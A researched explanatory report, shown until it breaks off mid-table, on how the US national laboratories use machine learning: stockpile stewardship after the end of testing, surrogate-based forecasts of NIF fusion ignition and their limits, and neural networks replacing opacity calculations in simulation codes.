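# Artificial intelligence in the US national laboratories: simulation, pattern recognition and nuclear-security computing

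## The laboratories, the end of nuclear testing and the need for prediction

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, several of which date back to the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Ten belong to the department's Office of Science and do mostly unclassified research, in fields from particle physics to materials. Three others, known as the weapons laboratories, design and assess US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, with sites in both states. Their scientists use machine learning to speed up physics simulations, pick signals out of sensor data and help design parts. Since 2025 they have also run commercial language models on classified supercomputers. Much of this work dates back to 1992, when the United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons. Since then, the people who vouch for its warheads have had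 to predict how the warheads would perform without being able to check by detonating one.

Private contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories as federally funded research and development centres, which the government pays for and a university, nonprofit or company operates. The department runs the remaining one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Under the usual "management and operating" contract, the contractor employs the scientists and manages the site, and the department can change contractors without breaking up the laboratory. The model dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, and Congress carried it into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page puts the contractors' fees below 3.5 per cent of annual operating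 costs on average, and credits the model with attracting scientists who would probably not work for the government directly. One reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, is that many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors. At Los Alamos, most of the people who use AI work for the contractor, a company called Triad National Security, but the computers and data they use belong to the government.

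The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the department, is responsible for US warheads. It also works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to counter nuclear terrorism. NNSA's federal staff oversee about 59,000 contractor employees at eight sites, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The sites are the weapons laboratories, four production sites and the former test ground in Nevada. Each warhead type is assigned to a laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory is the design agency for four of the seven weapon systems on alert. Livermore looks after the W80-1 and W87-0 warheads, according to SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*. Sandia concentrates on engineering. All three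 share NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme (ASC), which pays for the weapons simulation codes and the supercomputers that run them.

### What replaced the tests

By its own count, the United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025). *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) puts the rate at about one a week at the height of the Cold War, and describes the tests as "final exams" for the laboratories' scientists and engineers as well as for the warheads. Its co-author Victor Reis ran the Department of Energy's defence programmes from 1993 to 1999 and chaired the group that planned what would come after testing.

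In 1992 Congress passed, and President George H. W. Bush signed, a nine-month moratorium on nuclear testing. President Clinton extended it in July 1993 and promised to look for other ways to maintain confidence in the weapons. The 1992 law also barred US tests after September 1996 unless another country tested first. Several have done so, and the halt now depends on each president's decision. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force.

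Stockpile stewardship replaced nuclear testing. The programme keeps warheads safe and reliable using simulation codes, records of the old tests, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A simulation code typically divides an object into small cells and calculates how pressure, temperature and motion change in each over a series of tiny time steps. The experiments provide data for checking the codes. In a hydrodynamic experiment, according to GAO, a material that cannot sustain a chain reaction replaces the weapon's plutonium, and a shock makes it flow like a liquid. Subcritical experiments use high explosives to compress plutonium without producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA and its predecessor carried out 34 of them between the start of the moratorium and May 2024. Large lasers and pulsed-power machines briefly recreate the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear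 explosion in a very small volume. Because each kind of experiment covers only part of what happens in a weapon, scientists need the codes to combine the parts and the old test records for the only measurements of the whole process.

Three practices help establish how far such a code can be trusted, and a much simpler program, one that predicts how long a ball takes to fall, can illustrate them. Verification means checking that the program solves its equation correctly, for example against an answer worked out on paper. Validation means checking that the equation describes real balls well enough for the purpose, by timing balls dropped from a tower. Uncertainty quantification means working out how wrong the prediction may be and why. The program might predict two seconds, give or take a tenth, mostly because the tower's height is not known exactly. If the equation leaves out air resistance,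 the program still passes every check over 20 metres, where the omission hardly matters. It is badly wrong for a ball that falls from an aircraft, and the tower results would not reveal this. Extrapolation, the use of a model on inputs outside the range of the data behind it, is dangerous for this reason.

Plutonium poses a problem of this kind. When stewardship began, the metal had existed for barely 50 years and scientists knew little about how it ages. Many experts expected helium from its radioactive decay to collect into voids, making the metal swell and weaken. Researchers had seen no such swelling when Reis and colleagues wrote, and in 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, would last 85 years or more. But Reis and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody had complete data on how aged plutonium behaves under the conditions that high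 explosives create in a pit, so predictions about old warheads were still partly extrapolation.

The planners of 1993 also had a deadline, because the last people with experience of underground tests would soon retire. They gave themselves ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the fastest of the time. Speed would have to double about every nine months, rather than every 18 months as under Moore's law, the industry's rule of thumb. In 1995 the department set up ASC's predecessor, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, to meet this target. A Los Alamos fact sheet, *High-Performance Computing for National Security*, describes the initiative's mission as managing the shift from tests to computation as the basis for certifying weapons. NNSA (2022) later acknowledged that success was "far from certain". The laboratories met the speed target by working with manufacturers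 on machines in which thousands of processors share one calculation.

The idea that computation could replace testing was disputed from the start. In 1999 Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, all former senior officials, told the Senate that nobody had made the scientific case for doing without tests over the long term. Reis and colleagues consider the doubt answered because the secretaries of defence and energy certified the stockpile in every annual assessment up to 2016. But Reis led the planning and his co-authors worked for NNSA, so they are hardly neutral, and certification records informed judgement, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Some people also use their confidence in the codes to argue against testing. The Congressional Research Service cites Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, who wrote in November 2025 that a return to testing would let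 Russia and China catch up, because the United States already has more test data and much better computational tools.

The halt on testing is less secure than it was. In October 2025 President Trump called for nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, without specifying what kind. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said he did not expect explosive tests. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, still warned of a threat to resume testing. NNSA has a standing instruction to be ready to test a weapon from the existing stockpile, with "limited diagnostics", within 36 months of an order. One such test would add little to the records of past tests, so the laboratories would probably still rely on simulation even if testing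 resumed.

### From hand calculation to neural networks

Los Alamos relied on prediction before it had anything to test. In 1943 its theorists faced equations they could not solve exactly and had too little fissile material to test their ideas, so they turned to large-scale arithmetic. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes the group that did the calculations, whose members had the job title "computer". The group began that spring with about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists, and grew to 25. Mary Frankel, the first supervisor, wrote the instructions and split each problem into simple pieces so that several people with desk calculators could work on it at once. The group ran the more important calculations twice to catch mistakes.

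IBM punched-card machines arrived in early spring 1944 to run implosion simulations that were too laborious to do by hand. Each time step required taking a deck of cards once around the machine room, through about a dozen machine operations. In April the physicist Richard Feynman set up a race between the machines and the people who calculated by hand. The people stayed nearly level with the machines for two days, then began to tire.

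Those calculations all started from equations, whereas machine learning starts from examples. A program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the examples. Given a thousand timed falls of a ball, it can estimate the time of the next fall without using any law of motion. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result, and training changes the weights. For instance, a network that reads handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel and produces a score for each digit from 0 to 9.

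Two Los Alamos researchers were using such networks well before the current boom. In *Nonlinear Signal Processing Using Neural Networks*, Lapedes and Farber (1987) trained them to predict a series generated by the Glass-Mackey equation, a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences grow until forecasts fail. They reported accuracy orders of magnitude better than that of conventional methods. In a sequel, *How Neural Nets Work*, they argued that this succeeded because a network with two hidden layers (those between input and output) can approximate a very wide class of mathematical functions, then use the approximation to estimate values between known points or beyond them.

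A surrogate model applies the same idea. It is a fast statistical model that reproduces the outputs of a slow physics simulation. If a simulation of the air around a wing takes a day, an engineer can run it for 500 wing shapes, train a network on the results and then get an estimate for another shape in well under a second. The estimate is trustworthy only for wings that resemble the 500, and it inherits any error in the simulation. Transfer learning can reduce that error. The engineer first trains the network on the many simulated wings, then adjusts it using wind tunnel data from ten real ones. This appeals to weapons laboratories because they have many simulations but few experiments, which are expensive.

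Around 2000 the laboratories were also adopting data mining, the search for patterns in collections too large for people to examine. Livermore's Sapphire project trained software to find galaxies with an unusual bent shape in a radio survey of the sky, which astronomers had been doing by eye. The software learned from examples that people had labelled rather than by imitating a simulation. The same approach works for vibration records or images of machine parts.

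### Language models and classified computers

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, summarise a report or write computer code. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and most are made by private companies. An agent is a language model that plans steps, runs software tools, reads the results and continues with little human input. An agent told to find the stiffest bracket below a certain weight might write the input for a simulation, run it, check the result and try another shape. In its agenda for fiscal 2026, Los Alamos planned "thinking" agents to analyse information and "action" agents for work such as coding and running series of simulations.

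Laboratories that want to use these products on weapons problems face two barriers that ordinary customers do not. One is the air gap, the physical separation of a computer network from the internet and from less protected networks. Most customers use a commercial model over the internet, while it runs in its maker's data centre. On an air-gapped network, somebody has to bring in a copy of the model, on a disk for example, and do the same for each update. The other barrier is the law on Restricted Data, the US legal category for information on nuclear weapons design, nuclear material production and related matters. The category includes a detailed drawing of a warhead's nuclear components, and it would also include a language model's summary of that drawing.

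### Design, detection and launch

The Department of Energy's page *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE* lists several uses of AI in the design and upkeep of nuclear weapons. These include surrogate models to speed up simulation, "digital twins" (computer replicas of existing weapons) to predict ageing, and help with new materials and manufacturing. NNSA adopted an AI strategy for this work in 2023, and the department's Genesis Mission, which is to link its supercomputers, data and experimental facilities, includes the same aims. The department also hopes to drastically cut the time it takes to field a new weapon, but it presents this only as a possibility and gives no measurements. None of the listed uses involves deciding when to fire a weapon. A surrogate model's mistake would enter an engineering judgement, and colleagues would have months to find it if they looked.

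AI for detecting other countries' nuclear activity works with different data, mainly sensor signals, and fails in different ways. NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to validate models and refine the algorithms that detect foreign tests. The experiment dealt with "decoupled" explosions, in which a large underground chamber muffles the shock that reaches distant seismometers. An algorithm could miss such a test, or mistake an earthquake for one and contribute to a false accusation. According to NNSA, the United States has determined that China conducted a decoupled test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, but Kimball, at the Arms Control Association, replies that the available seismic data are inconclusive.

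Decisions to launch are also a separate matter. In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the armed forces carry out the order through their own command network. Whether AI should have any part in warning of an attack or advising the president is a grave question, and people may have only minutes to make these decisions. A well-validated surrogate model of an ageing component does not help answer that question.

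## Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility

Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) is one of the large lasers that partly replaced nuclear testing. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 5 December 2022, its 192 beams delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to a target, and fusion reactions inside the target released 3.15 MJ. It was the first laboratory fusion experiment to release more energy than the laser had put in. About a week earlier, Livermore researchers had combined a surrogate model with data from previous shots and estimated the chance of such a result at roughly 50 per cent. Unlike forecasts about ageing warheads, which may never be tested directly, this forecast was tested within days.

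### The shot and its purpose

The outer part of the target is a hohlraum, a gold cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. It holds a millimetre-scale diamond capsule with a layer of frozen deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen. The laser heats the hohlraum for about ten billionths of a second, producing X-rays that make the capsule implode. If the fuel in the centre becomes hot and dense enough, its nuclei fuse and release helium nuclei, which heat the fuel around them and cause more fusion. Ignition, under the definition the US National Academy of Sciences adopted in 1997, means that the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy. The ratio of fusion energy to laser energy is the target gain, which was about 1.5 in December 2022. This ratio excludes the electricity that ran the laser, which FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*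 put at 300 MJ, about 95 times the fusion output.

Ignition helps with stockpile stewardship by letting weapons scientists study how materials behave in conditions like those inside a detonating weapon, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos has since led its own ignition shot, which produced 2.4 MJ on 22 June 2025 using a hohlraum with windows around the middle, according to the laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025).

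Self-heating makes the result hard to predict, because a small flaw that cools the fuel early also prevents the heating that would have followed. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, a set of slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), reproduces Clark and colleagues' analysis of a 2012 shot. In simulation, a flawless capsule produced nearly 80 times as many neutrons as the real one. With the known flaws added, including uneven X-rays and the disturbance from the thin membrane that holds the capsule in place, a two-dimensional simulation still gave 2.6 times the real number of neutrons, and a three-dimensional one gave 1.4 times.

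On 8 August 2021 NIF came close to ignition, producing 1.35 MJ of fusion energy from a 1.9 MJ laser pulse. The laboratory repeated the shot several times with the same design, but every repeat produced less energy than the original, because no two capsules are identical and the laser never fires in exactly the same way. For the next attempt, a design team led by the physicist Annie Kritcher used a laser upgrade to drive a thicker capsule, which could tolerate more defects, and made the implosion more symmetrical. FedScoop reported that the team designed the shot using conventional simulations and experience, and used machine learning only to predict the result.

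### How the forecast worked

Livermore calls its combination of simulation, machine learning and experimental data "cognitive simulation", or CogSim. The forecast began with an ensemble, a large set of simulations with different inputs. By October 2022 the group had run tens of thousands of two-dimensional simulations of the August 2021 shot, according to *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, by Kruse, Kur and colleagues. (N221204 and N210808 are NIF's labels for the December 2022 and August 2021 shots.) The group used HYDRA, a radiation-hydrodynamics code that calculates how material flows while radiation heats it.

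Each simulation had its own values for eight uncertain inputs. Five set the timing of the shock waves, the strength and length of the X-ray pulse, the amount of unwanted material that mixes into the fuel, and the strength of one band of X-rays. The other three describe unevenness, with one for a push to one side and two for squashing or stretching of the capsule at different times. Kustowski and colleagues put the usual number of simulations for such a problem at about 30,000. A regular grid of 30,000 points would allow fewer than four values for each input.

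The team then trained a neural network to reproduce the simulations. Given the eight inputs, this surrogate predicts seven quantities that NIF's instruments measure, including the number of neutrons (which indicates the fusion energy), the temperature of the fuel and how tightly it was compressed. The team needed a surrogate because the next stage requires about a million evaluations. A single HYDRA calculation can take days, as team member Kelli Humbird explained in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*.

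That next stage is Bayesian inference, which works backwards from a measurement to its likely causes. It starts with a range of plausible values for each input and gives more weight to those that reproduce what the instruments recorded. If the hot fuel in one shot drifted sideways, for example, inputs with a lopsided push become more probable. The team used a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, in which a program moves step by step through the possible inputs and selects those that fit the data well most often. The selected inputs serve as a sample of the probable flaws.

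Applying the inference to several shots of one design yields a distribution of the flaws to expect from shot to shot. *Understanding Performance Variability in Mega-Joule Class Inertial Confinement Fusion Implosions* calls this a "global" probability distribution, learned from repeated shots. But few shots were available. A diagram in the slides of Kustowski and colleagues shows the August 2021 shot and three repeats from that October and November. Four shots with seven measurements each supply 28 numbers, while eight inputs require 44 to be estimated: eight averages, eight spreads and 28 correlations between pairs. The estimate therefore has to rely partly on assumptions, and *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, by Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, lists experts' prior judgements among the ingredients of the prediction.

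The December design had a thicker capsule and a stronger laser pulse, so the surrogate for the old design no longer matched it. The team may have only two weeks to make a prediction before a shot, which is not enough time to run another 30,000 simulations. Instead, it ran a small set for the new design, choosing the inputs by stochastic collocation, a technique for estimating an average from a few well-placed points. It then used transfer learning to adjust the old surrogate to the new simulations. Kustowski and colleagues say that a few dozen simulations are enough for this adjustment.

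Finally, the team applied the flaws from the old shots, with slight changes, to the new design and worked out how often the fusion energy would exceed the laser energy. The calculation amounts to this integral:

$$P(\text{ignition}) = \int \mathbf{1}\big[\,Y(x,\theta) > E\,\big]\; p(\theta \mid D)\; d\theta$$

Here $x$ is the new design and $\theta$ is one combination of the eight uncertain inputs. $Y(x,\theta)$ is the fusion energy that the surrogate predicts for that design with those flaws, and $E$ is the laser energy, 2.05 MJ. The bold $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition in brackets is true and zero if it is false. $D$ is the data from earlier shots, and $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the probability of each combination of flaws given those data. The integral adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to ignition. A computer can approximate it by drawing combinations at random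 and counting how many give more than 2.05 MJ. If 5,020 out of 10,000 do, the forecast is 50.2 per cent.

The forecast could be wrong because the surrogate, or the code behind it, miscalculates $Y$. It also assumes that $p(\theta \mid D)$, learned from capsules made in 2021, still describes the flaws of a thicker capsule made later. Kritcher told reporters that capsule defects were the "main driver" of performance, and such defects are also among the harder things to model. An unusually good or bad batch of capsules could therefore make the forecast wrong even if the surrogate were perfect.

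### Fifty per cent before, 74 per cent after

Published accounts give two different probabilities of ignition for the December shot, about 50 per cent and 74 per cent. The laboratory had the lower figure before the shot. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, the team finished its analysis in late November and presented it to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. That account gives a 50.2 per cent chance of ignition, compared with 17.3 per cent for the August 2021 design. When the government announced the result on 13 December, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, spoke of a "better than 50% chance". Kruse and colleagues also give approximately 50 per cent, and an Imperial College London notice for a talk about the shot gives "around 50%" a week before it.

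The higher figure comes from *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, which Spears, Brandon and colleagues published in *Science* in August 2025. Their model combines radiation-hydrodynamics simulations, deep learning (neural networks with many layers), experimental data and Bayesian statistics. They report a probability of more than 70 per cent that the shot would ignite, which Gizmodo gives as 74 per cent. The statistical analysis took over 30 million CPU hours, or about 3,400 years on a single processor.

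According to the abstract in *Science*, the team used the model to make this prediction "prior to the experiment". That is hard to reconcile with earlier records. In November 2023, almost a year after the shot, Kustowski and colleagues still put the probability at 48 per cent. (Their slides do contain a probability of 0.74, but for a different design that nobody had yet fired.) Humbird, a co-author of the *Science* paper, also told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50 to 70 per cent. The 74 per cent is therefore best read as a hindcast, a calculation of what an improved model would have predicted. Hindcasts can show whether better physics brings a model closer to the data, but they are weaker evidence that it can predict new results, because people who already know the result may unintentionally keep the changes that lead towards it.

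The estimated chance of ignition is less certain for the older design than for the new one. Kustowski and colleagues put it at 7 per cent, the laboratory's earlier account gave 17.3 per cent, and neither source explains the difference. The four shots in 2021 all failed to reach ignition, but they do not show which estimate is right, because four failures in a row would happen 75 per cent of the time if the true chance were 7 per cent and 47 per cent of the time if it were 17.3 per cent.

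### What one success can prove

Suppose that one forecaster had given the December shot a 50 per cent chance and another had given it 74 per cent, both in advance. The shot then succeeds. To compare the forecasters, divide the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

$$\frac{0.74}{0.50} = 1.48$$

The success favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.48. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now think it about 60 per cent likely that the second has the better model. A failed shot would have favoured the first forecaster by a factor of 0.50/0.26, or about 1.9.

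It would take eight successes in a row to tell the two forecasters apart with some confidence, say by a factor of 20. But if the second forecaster's 74 per cent is correct, roughly one shot in four will fail, and each failure cuts that forecaster's lead almost in half. With those failures included, the comparison would take about 25 shots on average. Kustowski and colleagues put the number of full-scale shots with deuterium and tritium at about ten a year, while Humbird spoke in 2025 of a couple of dozen ignition attempts. The comparison would therefore take one to two and a half years, and both forecasters would have to state a probability before each shot.

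The December result is better evidence that the new design was an improvement than that the forecasting method works. The result was about 3 times as likely under the forecast for the new design as under the forecast for the old one, using the laboratory's first figures, and about 7 times as likely using those in the 2023 slides. It supports the forecasting method only mildly, because a failure would have been equally consistent with a 50 per cent forecast.

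The team had predicted a range of energies as well as a probability of ignition, and the range allows a slightly stricter test. Brian Spears, who led the work, recalled that the measured value fell towards the upper end of the range that should contain half of all outcomes. The laboratory also reported a projected yield of two to three times the 2021 record, or about 2.7 to 4 MJ, which includes the actual 3.15 MJ. However, a 50.2 per cent chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ means that the median prediction was close to 2.05 MJ, only one and a half times the record. The projection must therefore describe something other than the median, perhaps the likely energy if the capsule ignited.

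### The record on later shots

Humbird also said in the laboratory's account of the shot that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." The team planned to make more predictions throughout 2023. By that November, Kustowski and colleagues reported that predictions for later shots were beginning to form a validation set. Their slides plot further shots at 2.05 MJ against the region predicted to contain half of the outcomes. They concluded that these shots "validated the predictions", but the slides do not give the number that fell inside the region. That number matters because about half the shots should fall outside if the forecasts are sound. If nearly all of them fell inside, the region was too large.

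The next, harder test was to extend the model from 1.9 MJ shots to 2.2 MJ shots. Humbird, Gaffney and Kur announced the first such predictions in *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments*. They describe this as a test of extrapolation, but their summary gives no scores for the predictions.

The energies of later ignition shots are public. The table adds those that the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM lists to the first success.

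| Date of shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Target gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 18 November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 23 February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The list shows that ignition has become repeatable, but it cannot be used to judge the accuracy of the forecasts because it leaves out the shots that failed. A forecaster who always gave a 99 per cent chance of ignition would look excellent against a list of successes. The list also shows that fusion yield depends heavily on factors other than laser energy. The shots of February and April 2025 used almost the same laser energy, but the April shot released over 70 per cent more fusion energy.

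The team wants to use its forecasts to choose between designs before firing them. In 2023 Kustowski and colleagues compared three untested designs. The best had a 93 per cent chance of ignition, and the middle half of its predicted yields ran from 6.0 to 9.9 MJ. The worst had a 74 per cent chance, and the middle half of its predicted yields was much more spread out, from 1.9 to 8.6 MJ. A forecast as confident as 93 per cent is easier to test than the one from 2022, because a single failure would be about 7 times as likely under a 50 per cent forecast as under a 93 per cent one.

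### Correcting simulations with real shots

The 2022 forecast used real shots to learn about flaws and relied on HYDRA for the physics. Because the inference can match the data only by adjusting the eight inputs, it may wrongly attribute any errors in HYDRA's physics to flaws in the capsule. Transfer learning from simulations to experiments instead uses the measurements to change the network itself.

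In earlier versions of this approach, researchers trained a network to predict results from a design, then retrained its last layers on experiments. This was difficult at NIF because a shot has many design settings, and it is hard to find more than a dozen shots that differ in only ten of them. Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, avoided this problem by ignoring the design settings. Very different designs often produce similar temperatures and neutron counts, so the researchers trained a network to convert a simulation's predicted results into the results NIF would measure.

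The researchers used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to restore the original. Theirs reduced seven measurable quantities to five numbers and expanded them back to seven, so it had to learn how the quantities depend on each other, for instance how temperature relates to neutron count. They trained it on 160,000 HYDRA simulations, then retrained only its last two layers to convert the simulated results for a real shot into the measured ones. Of the 47 shots from the previous three years, they added the first 40 to the retraining data one by one, in the order NIF had fired them, and kept the seven most recent for testing.

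On those seven shots, the average error fell from about 110 per cent for the simulations alone to about 7 per cent. The error in the temperature from deuterium-tritium reactions fell from 200 to 7 per cent. The error in the duration of the fusion burn fell less, from 50 to 14 per cent, and the error in a measure of compression fell only from 14 to 8 per cent. The errors levelled off after 15 to 20 shots, which Humbird and colleagues attribute partly to the network's small size and partly to the similarity of the shots.

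These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. The simulations that did so badly were one-dimensional, took little computing and lacked the usual adjustments, so the 110 per cent error is not that of Livermore's best codes. The test was also easier because the shots were similar. A model that always guessed the average of past shots might have done fairly well too, but the paper does not include that comparison. The neutron-count error, which fell from 73 to 3 per cent, is the error in the count's logarithm. If the logarithm is 2, meaning a count of 100 in some unit, a 3 per cent error in the logarithm is an error of about 15 per cent in the count.

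Humbird and colleagues finished the paper in March 2021, five months before the 1.35 MJ shot, so their network's training data included no capsules that had ignited or come close. The network therefore had no examples of how HYDRA's errors change once self-heating takes over. The 2022 method was better suited to predicting ignition because it could simulate the new design, including its flaws, before anyone had fired it.

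### Error bars for a surrogate

An ordinary neural network gives a single prediction without estimating its error. One common way to estimate the error is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. Another is to give each of a network's internal weights a range of values, so that its predictions are also ranges. With either method, researchers have to check the ranges against simulations that were not used to train the network. If the ranges are calibrated, 90 per cent ranges for 1,000 new simulations should contain about 900 of the true results.

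In a presentation on Livermore's methods, Spears (2021) warned that existing uncertainty analyses were uncalibrated and needed validation against test data. Calibrating them takes a lot of computing because the team has to train a network many times with different settings to find ranges of the right width. Spears proposed using Sierra, then Livermore's flagship supercomputer, for the search. Adding images of the implosion to the data halved one of the uncertainties.

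*Meaningful uncertainties from deep neural network surrogates of large-scale numerical simulations* (2020) addresses the same problem using 92,630 two-dimensional HYDRA simulations. They vary nine inputs, some of which represent possible deficiencies in the code's physics and unknown details of the X-ray drive. Calibration against simulations can show that the surrogate stays close to HYDRA, but not that HYDRA stays close to a real capsule. Including possible physics errors in the inputs helps by covering the errors that researchers have thought of. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) acknowledges that even its most complex models, with millions of lines of code, never simulate reality perfectly.

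### Outside the training range

Ignition makes extrapolation especially risky for a surrogate. Nothing constrains a network's predictions to follow the physics beyond its training examples, and once self-heating starts, a small improvement in the implosion can multiply the energy released. A network trained only on weak implosions could predict a gradual rise in energy where the real rise is steep.

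Livermore runs new simulations for each new design, even if only a few dozen. Kustowski and colleagues argue that these simulations keep extrapolations physically plausible. That is an advantage over fitting a curve to past shots, but the forecast still depends on HYDRA in conditions where nobody has checked the code, and on flaws that researchers inferred from a different design.

Others object to how most surrogates handle time. *Causal Multi-fidelity Surrogate Forward and Inverse Models for ICF Implosions* (2025) points out that they often reduce a whole implosion to averages, and that the usual kinds of network are not inherently causal. In a real implosion, each moment follows from the ones before it, and a causal surrogate would preserve that order. A network that connects only the starting conditions with the final averages can predict the energy well but give little insight into why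 a shot failed. The paper's title refers to both a forward model, which predicts results from causes, and an inverse model, which infers causes from results. Livermore researchers have also begun to let language-model agents propose capsule designs, so surrogates and codes will be used to evaluate shapes that no human designer has tried.

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), a planned upgrade to NIF would raise the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 2.6 MJ by adding glass to unused slots in its amplifiers, making fusion yields above 30 MJ possible. The upgrade is meant to reproduce more of the extreme conditions of a thermonuclear explosion. Kustowski and colleagues have suggested using their forecasts to help decide on such upgrades, and they found signs in their simulations that performance may level off afterwards. Yields that high would be more than three times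 the highest in the table, so any forecast for the upgraded laser will be an extrapolation until NIF starts firing at the new energy.

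## Learned models inside weapons simulation codes

The surrogate in Livermore's ignition forecast replaced a whole simulation. A network can also replace one slow part of a simulation code while the rest still solves its equations. This keeps more of the physics, but the network's errors feed back into the calculation at every time step. NNSA wants both kinds of surrogate for its work on warheads. It publishes little about the weapons codes, so the best public evidence comes from codes for fusion, materials and astrophysics that solve similar equations.

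### Where the computing time goes

At each time step, a radiation-hydrodynamics code such as HYDRA moves the material, works out how strongly each cell absorbs and emits radiation, and passes energy between the cells. The equations of motion are the same for every material, so the code needs a separate source for the properties of gold, plastic or hydrogen. A code can quickly look up a property in a table that physicists have computed in advance. Most codes do this for many properties, according to *Roadmap for warm dense matter physics* (Vorberger, Graziani and colleagues, 2025).

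Opacity is the strength with which a material absorbs radiation of each frequency. When matter and radiation share one temperature, opacity depends only on that temperature and the density, so a code can look it up in a table. In a laser-heated hohlraum, matter and radiation don't share one temperature, and opacity depends on the whole spectrum of radiation passing through the cell, which is too complicated for a table. The code then has to calculate how electrons are spread over hundreds or thousands of energy levels, in every cell and at every step. This is called an NLTE (non-local thermodynamic equilibrium) calculation. A two-dimensional hohlraum simulation may need tens to hundreds of millions of these calculations, and a three-dimensional one about a thousand times more, according to *Atoms in Dense Plasmas* (2024). At a millisecond each, 100 million of them take 28 hours of processor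 time. A more detailed atomic model can easily need a second for each, which raises the total to more than three years.

*Transfer Learning for the Reproduction of High-Fidelity Opacity Spectra* puts the share of computing time that goes on these opacities at anywhere from 10 to over 90 per cent. The share matters because it limits what a network can save. If one part takes a fraction $f$ of the run time and a network makes that part $s$ times faster, the whole simulation becomes faster by a factor of

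$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

In a simulation of two merging neutron stars, the opacity calculation (here for neutrinos) took 70 per cent of the computing time. *A Hybrid Neural Network Emulator for M1 Neutrino Reaction Rates* (2026) describes a network that did this calculation about 12 times faster. That should have made the whole simulation 2.8 times faster, but the measured speed-up was 2.2. The factor of 12 covers only evaluating the network, which may explain the difference. Even an infinitely fast network could not have made the simulation more than 3.3 times faster.

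Kluth, Humbird and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks for NLTE*, sort surrogates by how often the simulation code uses them. The code uses a network "in the loop" at every time step, one "on the loop" about every thousand steps, and one "around the loop" once per simulation. The surrogate in the ignition forecast was used around the loop, but an opacity network has to be used at every time step.

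### Absorption and emission of radiation

Kluth, from France's atomic energy commission, and colleagues at Livermore tested such a network inside HYDRA. They simulated a spherical hohlraum made of krypton, for which the usual atomic-physics code, Cretin, tracked 1,808 energy levels and 98,531 transitions. The network's 42 inputs are the density, the electron temperature and the radiation intensity in 40 frequency bands. Its 80 outputs are the absorption and emission in each band. Autoencoders compress the radiation to two numbers and each output spectrum to four, so the network in the middle has to connect only a few quantities. The data came from 66,000 Cretin calculations, which used radiation from HYDRA runs of ten laser pulses for training and an eleventh for testing.

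The network cut the run time from 434 to 65 seconds. Its accuracy depended heavily on the training data, as the table shows. Each entry gives the mean error in per cent, with the largest error in brackets. The Planck and Rosseland means both average absorption over frequency. The Rosseland mean gives most weight to the gaps between absorption lines, where radiation escapes most easily.

| Quantity | Idealised radiation | Realistic radiation, first data set | Realistic radiation, larger data set |
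|---|---|---|---|
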